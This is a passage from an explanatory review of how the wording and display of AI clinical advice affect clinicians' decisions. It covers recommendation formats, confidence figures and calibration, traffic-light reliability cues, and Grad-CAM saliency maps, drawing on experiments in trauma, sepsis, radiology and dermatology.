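Other explanations are possible. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have found this unreasonable. Participants in the flag groups also saw no message when the model favoured medical help, so they received fewer messages as well as milder ones.

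A drawback of flags is that they weaken good advice as well as bad. Adam and colleagues could not measure this drawback because they compared responses by race and religion and did not score them as right or wrong.

### Recommendations in paediatric trauma

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, used cases with known answers. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma providers from six US health systems. Each participant watched 12 short videos based on real injured children, in which a voice reported the findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

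Three of the cases had no AI. Three had a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. Six had the same display plus, at the end, a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment. The researchers set the recommendations so that 9 of the 12 were correct.

Without AI, participants were right on about 56% of decisions. With the information display, they were right on 55% of the decisions they made while the voice was still speaking and 65% of those they made afterwards. When recommendations were added, they were right on 64% and 68%, respectively.

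Recommendations plus information clearly outperformed no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.70), but information alone did not (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The most relevant comparison for wording is recommendations plus information against information alone, and it was inconclusive (1.44, 0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15). Even a clear difference would not have shown the effect of wording alone, because the recommendations came with risk estimates that the other display lacked.

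Participants submitted 134 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation cases before the recommendation appeared. When they had already answered and then saw the recommendation, they corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers (23%) after correct advice and changed 2 of 31 right answers (6%) to wrong ones after incorrect advice. The net gain of 13 correct decisions adds about 3 percentage points to accuracy, but accuracy was at least 8 points higher than without AI. Some of the remaining difference may come from people who waited for the recommendation before answering, and some may be due to chance.

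### When firmer wording should help

In Adam and colleagues' experiment, firmer advice did harm, while in the trauma study it seemed to help. The switching formula suggests how both can be true. Suppose firmer wording makes clinicians more likely to follow all advice, so that the helpful and harmful switching rates both rise by an amount d. Then

change in accuracy = d × (b − c)

where b − c is simply the AI's accuracy minus the clinician's. Firmer wording should therefore help when the AI is more accurate than the clinician and harm when it is less accurate.

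This fits the trauma study, in which the recommendations were right 75% of the time, compared with about 56% for unaided participants. It also fits the hotline experiment, where the biased AI's advice depended on race and religion but the clinicians' own decisions did not.

Firmer wording can raise average accuracy while lowering it for a minority of patients. Suppose clinicians are right 75% of the time for all patients, and an AI is right 90% of the time for most patients but only 60% of the time for a minority who make up a tenth of the total. If firmer wording makes clinicians who disagree with the AI 20 percentage points more likely to switch to its answer, whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points for the majority and falls by 3 points for the minority. Overall accuracy still rises by 2.4 points, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would consider the new wording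 a success.

All this is inference. To test it, researchers would have to word the same AI outputs in two ways and show them to clinicians who had already answered cases with known solutions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers. Only two compared styles of communication. One was the hotline experiment, and the other measured attitudes.

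Chanda and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that dermatology physicians accepted more of the AI's correct advice and resisted less of its incorrect advice when they thought its citations supported its answer. But acceptance of correct and incorrect advice need not rise equally. In the earlier example of a clinician who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, firmer wording would still improve overall accuracy if it raised acceptance of incorrect advice by up to 1.9 times as much as acceptance of correct advice.

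### One treatment or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that a list of options made clinicians more vulnerable to a bad recommendation. Regulators distinguish such a list from a directive, and designers might expect it to protect clinicians.

In late 2025, 228 US critical care physicians each chose treatments for up to six complicated sepsis patients. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans, which covered how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see the AI's one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without AI.

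| Advice shown | Physicians who chose a top-rated plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown which options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12). They also did better than unaided physicians (p = 0.077) and those shown which options to consider (p = 0.14), but these differences could be due to chance.

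The single recommendation did not lower accuracy, although by the reasoning above it should have, since the AI was worse than the physicians on these cases. This was apparently because physicians adapted the advice instead of just accepting or rejecting it. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of them chose a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressors. Unaided physicians chose those neighbouring plans 25.5% of the time (p = 0.09 for the difference). The neighbouring plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away.

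A wrong recommendation can therefore move a physician from a wrong answer to a right one, which the switching formula does not account for. This can happen with 15 plans in a graded order, but not when the choice is between police and medical help.

However, physicians did not become good at judging the advice. They chose the exact plan the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was no clearer for good recommendations than for poor ones. The milder formats did not prevent over-reliance either. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without AI. When the AI wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, physicians chose them only 4.1% of the time, down from 15.5%.

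Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation takes little effort to read, which leaves more attention for the patient. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. The formats differed in content as well as wording, so the experiment doesn't show that "give this" works better than "consider this" for the same treatment.

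The study also shows why an AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to how firmly to word its advice. On the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the AI's recommendations appeared better overall than the original clinicians' decisions. That advantage disappeared among the patients for whom clinicians most want help, those with abnormal results in several organ systems or with widely differing plausible treatments.

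### The same advice from a colleague or an AI

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) changed only the name of the adviser. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis prepared by human experts. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. The researchers attributed the suggestions to "CHEST-AI" in half of the experiment and to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist, in the other half, and described both advisers as performing on par with experts.

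Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower in quality on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. The other physicians' ratings showed no clear difference. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice had a much larger effect on accuracy than the label. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other physicians.

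A questionnaire about the AI would therefore have suggested that radiologists discounted its advice, when their diagnoses showed no sign of this.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, repeated the comparison with 222 physicians and only correct advice. This time the label made no difference to quality ratings. When the advice came without marks on the X-ray, accuracy was higher if it was labelled as coming from an AI (odds ratio 2.10, 95% interval 1.22 to 3.59). With marks, the published results imply a ratio of only about 1.2. The differences were small and not significant when radiologists and the other physicians were analysed separately. Because all the advice was correct, following it more closely could only help, so the study did not test whether the AI label also makes physicians more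 likely to switch to a wrong answer.

Taken together, the two experiments give a designer little reason to expect much from the label.

### Advice that stays on file

A clinician may also respond differently if other people can later see what the AI advised. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

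The radiologists first read without AI. In later sessions they saw results they believed came from real AI programs, though the researchers had written the results and made 12 of them wrong. In one session, the experimenter told them that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete it.

| Errors on cases where the AI was wrong | No AI | Result deleted | Result kept |
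|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 cases) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Unnecessary follow-up scans (8 cases) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Wrong advice greatly increased both kinds of error. Keeping the result on file seemed to make both slightly more common, but only the difference in unnecessary scans was statistically significant (p = 0.03). In a fourth session, the AI's result stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area. Radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers in this session, but it always came last, so practice may have helped.

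The researchers analysed only five radiologists, so the eight false alarms gave 40 readings, and the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two of them. The study is a reason to run a larger trial, but it is far too small to justify deleting AI results. Deleting them would also make errors harder to investigate.

Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists may consider it legally safer to agree with an AI when its result is on record. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect could be larger in practice. Physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed also worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with a recommendation that stays in the health record. This fear may be realistic. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes an experiment in which people judged a fictional physician who had accepted or rejected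 an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose that harmed the patient. The experiment measured people's views on the physician's liability, not anyone's treatment decisions.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often say they want clear recommendations. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their display, 17 wanted it to include the recommended treatment, and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need that treatment. One physician, asked about a display that showed "medium risk", wanted to know "is it recommended, or is it not?"

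After the experiment, participants preferred recommendations plus information to no AI, but they were divided over the recommendations, which 18 said they had considered and 12 said they had ignored. They worried less about the information display, which one resident called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that a summary can also mislead by emphasising the wrong finding or leaving out something the team hasn't checked. Participants rated the information display as more effective than no AI, although it had not clearly improved their decisions.

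In the sepsis experiment, 23 physicians who had been shown which options to avoid commented that they would rather know what to do. Their preference matched the results here, since physicians given a single recommendation made better choices.

Researchers rarely collect enough data to compare attitudes, actions and performance. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 20 measured attitudes, 18 measured actions such as accepting or rejecting advice, and 33 measured performance, but only five measured all three. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical care.

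## Showing how confident the AI is

The mildest wording for the patient recovering from bowel surgery was just the number "30%". Clinicians often say they want a figure like this. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who use AI on chest X-rays every day. One said she trusts the AI more when it shows confidence levels, and another said they were among the most useful things on the screen. But more trust helps only if clinicians place it in the right outputs, and "confidence" can mean at least three things.

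### Three numbers for one patient

The 30% is a probability of disease. It means that of 100 patients with findings like hers, about 30 will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

That probability may also be uncertain. The range around the 30% might be 27% to 33% if the model was trained on thousands of patients like her, but 5% to 55% if it was trained on only a handful.

Past accuracy is the share of earlier outputs that turned out to be right. If the software gives a yes-or-no answer using a 50% cutoff, it would output "no sepsis" for this patient and be right for about 70% of patients like her. A screen showing "no sepsis, 70% confidence" therefore describes the same patient as one showing "30% risk of sepsis". A doctor in a hurry might mistake the 70% for her risk, or might read only "no sepsis" and send her back to bed.

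Past accuracy also depends on which cases count as similar. A model may be correct for 95% of all ward patients, most of whom are obviously well, but for only 70% of those with a fever and a fast pulse.

### Calibration, and how it fails in a new hospital

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A hospital can check this by taking the patients to whom the model gave a risk of about 30% and counting how many developed sepsis. Out of 200 such patients, about 60 should have. If only 30 did, the model's "30%" means 15%. A small hospital may take a long time to notice this error. Among 20 such patients, the expected number of cases is six, but even with a perfectly calibrated model there would be three or fewer about one time in nine.

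Calibration is separate from the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. If 5% of ward patients develop sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't show which patients are more likely to develop it. A model that doubles every patient's true risk still ranks patients in the right order, so its sensitivity and specificity can be high even though its probabilities are twice what they should be.

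Moving a model to another hospital can spoil its calibration even if the software stays the same. Suppose that 10% of monitored patients at the original hospital developed sepsis. As in the earlier chest X-ray example, an estimate of 30% then means that the patient's findings multiplied the starting odds by 3.86. At the new hospital only 4.4% of monitored patients develop sepsis, perhaps because it monitors every ward and not just the ones with the sickest patients. Her findings are the same evidence as before, but the starting odds are now 0.046:

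true odds = 0.046 × 3.86 = 0.178, or a probability of 15%

The software still displays 30%, because the old hospital's starting odds are built into it.

Once measured, this error is easy to correct by multiplying every patient's odds by about 0.41. Other differences are harder to fix. If doctors at the old hospital ordered a certain blood test for everyone, but doctors at the new one order it only when they already suspect sepsis, the same result means something different, and no single correction will work for every patient.

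### The treatment threshold

A miscalibrated number does harm when it moves a patient across the line between treating and not treating. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one, both compared with giving no treatment. On average, treatment gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

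p* = H / (H + B)

Treating is better on average when the patient's risk is above the threshold. If the benefit is four times the harm (H = 1, B = 4), the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A clinician should then treat a patient whose risk is 30%, but not one whose risk is 15%.

If the display shows a probability of 0.30 but the true frequency is 0.15, a clinician who reasons perfectly from the display will treat patients who would be better off without treatment. The table shows the result for 100 of these patients.

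| Per 100 patients treated | If 0.30 were true | At the true 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 30 | 15 |
| Total benefit (4 each) | 120 | 60 |
| Healthy patients | 70 | 85 |
| Total harm (1 each) | 70 | 85 |
| Net result | +50 | −25 |

Leaving all 100 untreated would give a net result of zero, so acting on the display is worse than doing nothing. The opposite error is worse still in this example. If the display shows 0.15 and the true frequency is 0.30, the clinician withholds treatment that would have gained 50. Some errors make no difference, because a patient at a true 0.40 gets the same treatment if the display shows 0.60.

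The threshold varies with the test or treatment. Taking blood cultures does little harm, so H might be 1 and B 19, which gives a threshold of 0.05. For a treatment whose harm to the healthy equals its benefit to the sick, the threshold is 0.5. A clinician can use one calibrated probability for all these decisions, but can use the recommendation "start antibiotics" for only one of them.

A range around the probability is useful when the clinician has time to learn more. If the clinician has to decide at once, an average of 30% justifies the same decision whether the range runs from 25% to 35% or from 5% to 55%, because gains and harms both change in proportion to the probability. If there is time for a second opinion and the threshold for acting is 20%, the second opinion is worth more with the wide range, because a better estimate of the risk might fall below the threshold. With the narrow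 range, it would still be above 20%.

A model's past accuracy would be most useful for checking its predicted probabilities against local outcomes. For example, next to a predicted sepsis risk of 30%, a hospital new to the model could display that only 15% of its own patients with that score developed sepsis.

### Seven probabilities, one score or similar images

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested how the form of the AI's output affects diagnosis. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. For each image of a pigmented skin lesion, participants chose one of seven diagnoses, then saw one kind of support and could answer again.

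The same neural network produced three kinds of support. One display gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, another gave a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses. With the seven probabilities, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, a gain of 13.3 points (95% interval 11.5 to 15.2). The single probability and the similar images did not improve accuracy.

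Participants saw the images a second time with every display, so that can't explain why only one of the network's displays helped. Participants also improved when the seven probabilities came from the votes of 511 earlier human readers, so the format seems to matter whether the numbers come from a network or from people.

The single score probably failed because clinicians had to give a diagnosis, and a malignancy score of 84% still leaves three malignant diagnoses to choose from. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that it may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. That is plausible, but the experiment asked only for diagnoses, and the seven probabilities may work for simpler decisions too. When 11 dermatologists used them to reconsider patients they had already seen, they switched from removing a benign lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions, and they did not choose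 to leave more malignant lesions in place.

Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as the experiment went on. A different retrieval system did better in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, where average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, though with only nine readers. Extra material doesn't reliably make a plain prediction more useful. According to DHInsights, clinicians in dermatology experiments from 2026 improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a language model's explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

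Participants in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment responded to the size of the network's probabilities as well as their order. When they disagreed with the network, they changed their diagnosis more often if it gave its top choice a much higher probability than theirs. They mostly kept a diagnosis that the network ranked second or third, and rarely kept one that it ranked lower. The researchers inferred participants' confidence from how quickly they answered, and found that they changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 37.5% of the others. Experts gained nothing from the AI when they were confident, because they were usually right already.

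### When the numbers mislead

Tschandl and colleagues then altered the AI's output to mislead participants. Whenever the network gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median participant's accuracy had risen by 9.5% with the real probabilities but fell by 6.3% with the altered ones, and people at every level of experience were vulnerable.

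Because the researchers only rearranged the probabilities, a wrong diagnosis could have a probability as high as a right one normally would, and participants couldn't tell from the numbers that they should be careful. If people follow high probabilities more readily than low ones, as they did with the working network, they are most likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when its probability is high.

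A network can also become unreliable without sabotage. When Tschandl and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, it diagnosed 53.9% of them correctly, compared with 76.2% of curated images. Some of the lesions were of types it had never been trained on. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* notes that phone pictures vary in lighting, resolution, background and distance, which adds to the problem. Showing clinicians the network's past accuracy of 76% would have overstated its performance on these photographs by 22 percentage points.

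### A diagnosis with a percentage

Two Ulster University studies using X-rays of the arm and hand show how hard it is to find out what a confidence figure adds. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 12 radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports examined 18 cases each. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Finally, they saw the AI's yes-or-no answer on whether anything was abnormal, without a percentage.

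In 216 responses, the radiographers said twice that they would change their diagnosis and 35 times that they might. They had little reason to, since the AI agreed with their majority opinion on 26 of the 30 examinations. But in 66 of 144 judgements, the AI's map matched none of the areas the radiographer had marked as abnormal, and radiographers trusted the AI less when they disagreed with its map. The majority opinion also served as the correct answer, so the study can't show whether individual radiographers were right to keep their diagnosis when most of their colleagues disagreed with the AI.

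Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, then tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. The order was the same, but the AI's answer now came with a percentage showing how certain it was.

| Average accuracy | No AI | After the saliency map | After the diagnosis with percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
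| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Accuracy rose after participants saw the diagnosis but not after they saw the map. Everyone who saw the diagnosis also saw the percentage, so the percentage may have contributed nothing to the gain. Some of the gain could also have come from the diagnosis always being shown last. By then participants had looked at all the images again and were judging the whole examination instead of single images.

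The confidence percentages were a poor guide to whether the AI was right. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. In the four examples Rainey and colleagues show, it was right at 83.6% and 97.0% confidence and wrong at 65.2% and 99.3%. The 99.3% was its confidence that there was no abnormality, but it had missed one.

This is a useful warning about using such an AI in new hospitals, because both studies used the same type of network, trained on the same public collection of X-rays. The 2024 test images came from that collection, while the 2025 images came from a hospital in Australia. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers chose the images and defined the correct answers differently. Still, the drop from 26 out of 30 to 12 out of 21 is large, and a figure of 99.3% did not reflect it.

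### A traffic light for ChatGPT

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested whether cues about reliability help physicians use a language model's advice. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

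One study randomly assigned physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations alone or with two cues. One cue was ChatGPT's past accuracy on standard medical test questions. The other was a numerical rating and a traffic light specific to the case.

Under the trial's registered plan, as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models give 100%. GPT-5.1 therefore helped to rate its own advice, so the rating wasn't fully independent.

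Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, since physicians with similar training had followed planted errors in an earlier trial with GPT-4o. But a benefit at the low end of the interval would be too small to matter. As in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, physicians also earned points for the reasoning behind each answer, so the score isn't the share of correct diagnoses.

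The trial also cannot show which cue worked. The light may have produced the whole gain, or the benchmark figure may have done so by making physicians more careful throughout. One cue could even have done harm that the other outweighed. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with neither cue, only the benchmark figure, only the light, and both. A fifth group could see a light whose colour was random. If those physicians also improved, the benefit would come from the interruption and not from the information.

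A cue's value also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half the recommendations in the trial were flawed, which favors any cue that makes physicians more suspicious. Suppose a cue saves physicians from 20 in every 100 wrong recommendations but also makes them lose the benefit of 5 in every 100 right ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, the cue improves 10 decisions in every 100 and worsens 2.5, a net gain of 7.5. If only a tenth are wrong, as might be true of a good system, it improves 2 and worsens 4.5, a net loss of 2.5.

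### When the cue is wrong

A warning light is itself a prediction, so it can be wrong in two ways. It can show red for a sound recommendation, which encourages the physician to reject good advice. It can also show green for a flawed one, which is worse than showing no light because it encourages physicians to be less careful with a case that needs checking.

Using three models reduces this risk only if they make different mistakes. If each model misses 20% of flawed recommendations, independently of the others, all three miss the same flaw in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If they always miss the same flaws, the figure is still 20%. Language models learn from much the same text, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

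Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the models to detect. GPT-5.1 didn't reach them through its own reasoning, so it had no particular tendency to rate them highly. In ordinary use, the errors would be its own, and whatever led it to produce a wrong answer might also lead it to rate that answer highly. The trial doesn't show how often the light would flag these errors.

Another weakness of the rule for red is that it compares the models' stated confidence with ChatGPT's measured accuracy, which is valid only if the stated confidence is calibrated. If the models' stated confidence is routinely 95% but they are right 80% of the time, a benchmark accuracy of 85% would leave the light orange for most of their mistakes. A hospital could avoid this by setting the colours from its own records of how often recommendations with each rating were wrong.

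### Words, colours and withheld output

A designer can replace the number with a phrase such as "unlikely" or "high risk". Phrases are quicker to read, but two clinicians may interpret the same one differently, and a phrase can cover both sides of a treatment threshold. If the threshold is 20%, patients at 10% and 25% need different treatment, but "sepsis unlikely" fits both. Colours have the same drawback: in the traffic-light trial, orange could mean anything from just above ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy to just below complete confidence.

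A number avoids this but can look more exact than it is, as the 99.3% did. Showing "about 30%, above the usual threshold for antibiotics" would combine the two, provided the hospital has checked the calibration. Qazi and colleagues displayed a number and a colour together, so their trial doesn't show which works better for physicians.

Another option is to show nothing when the AI's confidence is low. This only works if low confidence identifies the errors. In Rainey and colleagues' four examples, hiding every answer below 90% would have removed one wrong answer and one right one, but left on the screen the wrong answer in which the AI was 99.3% confident. Such a filter would also have let through the rearranged skin-lesion probabilities just as it would the real ones.

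Showing low-confidence advice can still help, even when low confidence does identify weaker advice. Suppose that on low-confidence cases the AI is right 55% of the time and the clinician 65%, with independent errors. Only the AI is right in 19.25% of cases, and only the clinician in 29.25%. If the clinician switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, they gain 11.6 points of accuracy and lose 8.8, a net gain of about 2.8 points. If they switch in half of each group, they lose 5 points overall. Whether to show weak advice therefore depends on how well clinicians can judge it, as well as on whether the AI is less accurate than they are.

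Clinicians also need to know when the software has withheld an estimate. Students in a study by Lyell and colleagues prescribed unsafe drugs more often when an alert was missing than when they had no alert system. Clinicians could similarly read an empty field as reassurance, so a message such as "No reliable estimate for this patient" would be safer than a blank.

A planned trial may provide better evidence. Tundra Space's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation* describes a system that passes a language model's unreliable predictions to clinicians. It checks for disagreement between different models, answers that change when the same model runs again, and faults in the reasoning. Clinicians will work both with and without the system, in random order. The trial was not yet recruiting when Tundra Space listed it. A system like this could still miss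 an error that every model makes consistently and justifies well.

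## Showing the image regions and similar cases behind a prediction

A confidence figure gives a clinician no evidence to inspect, and the screen can show 99.3% whether the network has found a fracture or missed one. Many designers therefore add visual evidence, such as a coloured patch over part of the image or pictures of earlier patients with the same diagnosis, hoping it will help clinicians accept good predictions and reject bad ones. Whether this works depends partly on how the software produces the picture.

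### How Grad-CAM builds a saliency map

Several methods produce saliency maps, including Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which Grad-CAM and retrieving similar images were the two most common explanation methods in dermatology.

An image network processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a particular pattern appears at each place in the picture. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and the last layers detect more complicated ones, such as a hazy patch in a lung. The network combines the last feature maps into a score for each possible diagnosis.

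To explain a pneumonia score, Grad-CAM first calculates gradients: how much the score would change if each number in the last feature maps rose slightly. It averages the gradients across each feature map to get a single weight for that map. A positive weight means that more of the pattern raises the score. Grad-CAM then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results at each location and replaces negative totals with zero. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the feature maps and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, then

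value on the saliency map = max(0, w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + …)

Real networks have hundreds or more of these feature maps, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, pattern A is a hazy patch and pattern B is a crisp lung edge, which counts against pneumonia.

| Quarter of the X-ray | Pattern A (weight 0.5) | Pattern B (weight −0.4) | Weighted sum | Value on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
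| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower right | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The software enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, usually with red for the highest values, so the upper left quarter would be red. The upper right quarter lowered the score but would look the same as an area that had no effect, so the clinician sees the evidence for pneumonia but not the evidence against it.

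The colours don't show how confident the network is either. Software commonly rescales each map so that its highest value is red, so an X-ray with a predicted 4% chance of pneumonia can have as vivid a map as one with a predicted 96% chance.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. DenseNet-121, a common network for medical images, usually takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and reduces it to final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. On an X-ray that covers 35 cm of the patient, each cell is 5 cm wide, and a nodule 1 cm across fills about 3% of it. Smoothing hides the grid, so the overlay looks more precise than it is. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures, and that saliency maps in general are often noisy and can change substantially after small changes to the image.

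### Sensitivity is not a reason

A bright area on the map marks a part of the image that raised the score. The map doesn't show why the pattern there should count as disease, or as one disease rather than another. Pneumonia, fluid from a failing heart and a tumour can all whiten the same part of a lung, so a map can highlight the right place even when the diagnosis is wrong.

A map that highlights an irrelevant area can reveal a bad model, but a sensible-looking map doesn't prove that the model is good. If the brightest area is the letter "L" that the radiographer placed in the corner of a chest X-ray, the network has probably learned something about the hospital's equipment rather than about lungs. Maps may therefore be more useful to engineers looking for such shortcuts across thousands of images than to a clinician deciding about one patient.

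### Boxes and similar images

Engineers train a detector on images in which people have marked the abnormalities, so the location it marks with a box or target is part of its prediction. A Grad-CAM map, a kind of saliency map, may look similar, but it usually comes from a network trained only on which whole images showed the disease, not where the disease was. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, tested a detector-based system for chest CT scans. One network lists each suspected lung nodule with its coordinates and radius, and a second estimates how likely it is to be cancer. A radiologist can go to those coordinates and see whether there is a nodule or only a blood vessel.

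The network can also be used to find similar images. It converts each picture into a long list of numbers, and the software searches a collection for pictures whose lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of zero. For each patient, Xu and colleagues' software retrieved the two closest pictures with the same skin tone and the closest one with the opposite skin tone.

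Their display showed only pictures with the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the user saw three real melanomas that resembled it, even if 20 harmless moles in the collection resembled it more. Such a display can make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. Showing the closest pictures whatever their diagnosis would at least let the user see when their diagnoses differ. But the network would still determine which pictures counted as closest, and a network that confuses two diseases may also treat pictures of them as similar.

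### Marks on advice that is always right

In their second experiment, Gaube and colleagues tested the effect of arrows on chest X-rays as well as the label on the advice. Each physician saw four cases with arrows pointing at the abnormality and four without. The analysis excluded two of the eight X-rays, one because it was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because a technical fault removed its arrows.

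Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the physicians with less training in reading X-rays benefited more. They may be right, but the two gains are close, and the radiologists had less room to improve. The arrows also seemed to help the radiologists considerably on the most difficult X-ray.

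A senior radiologist placed the arrows and six others checked the material, so the experiment tested ideal marks, which a saliency map won't always match. All the advice was correct, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it. Arrows that only made every suggestion more persuasive would therefore have produced the same result. Physicians other than radiologists did rate the advice about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when it came with arrows.

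*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes another experiment limited by giving participants only correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair participants' performance.

Algorithm-generated maps have added less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The last increase, about 7 more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. Every neurosurgeon saw the map last, so the increase could also have come from looking at the scan again.

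### Maps beside a biased model

Regulators have called for explanations partly because they might help clinicians catch a model's errors. Testing this requires an experiment that includes such errors, and researchers ran one with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023.

Each participant was offered nine written cases of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had each caused the respiratory failure, and a case could have more than one cause.

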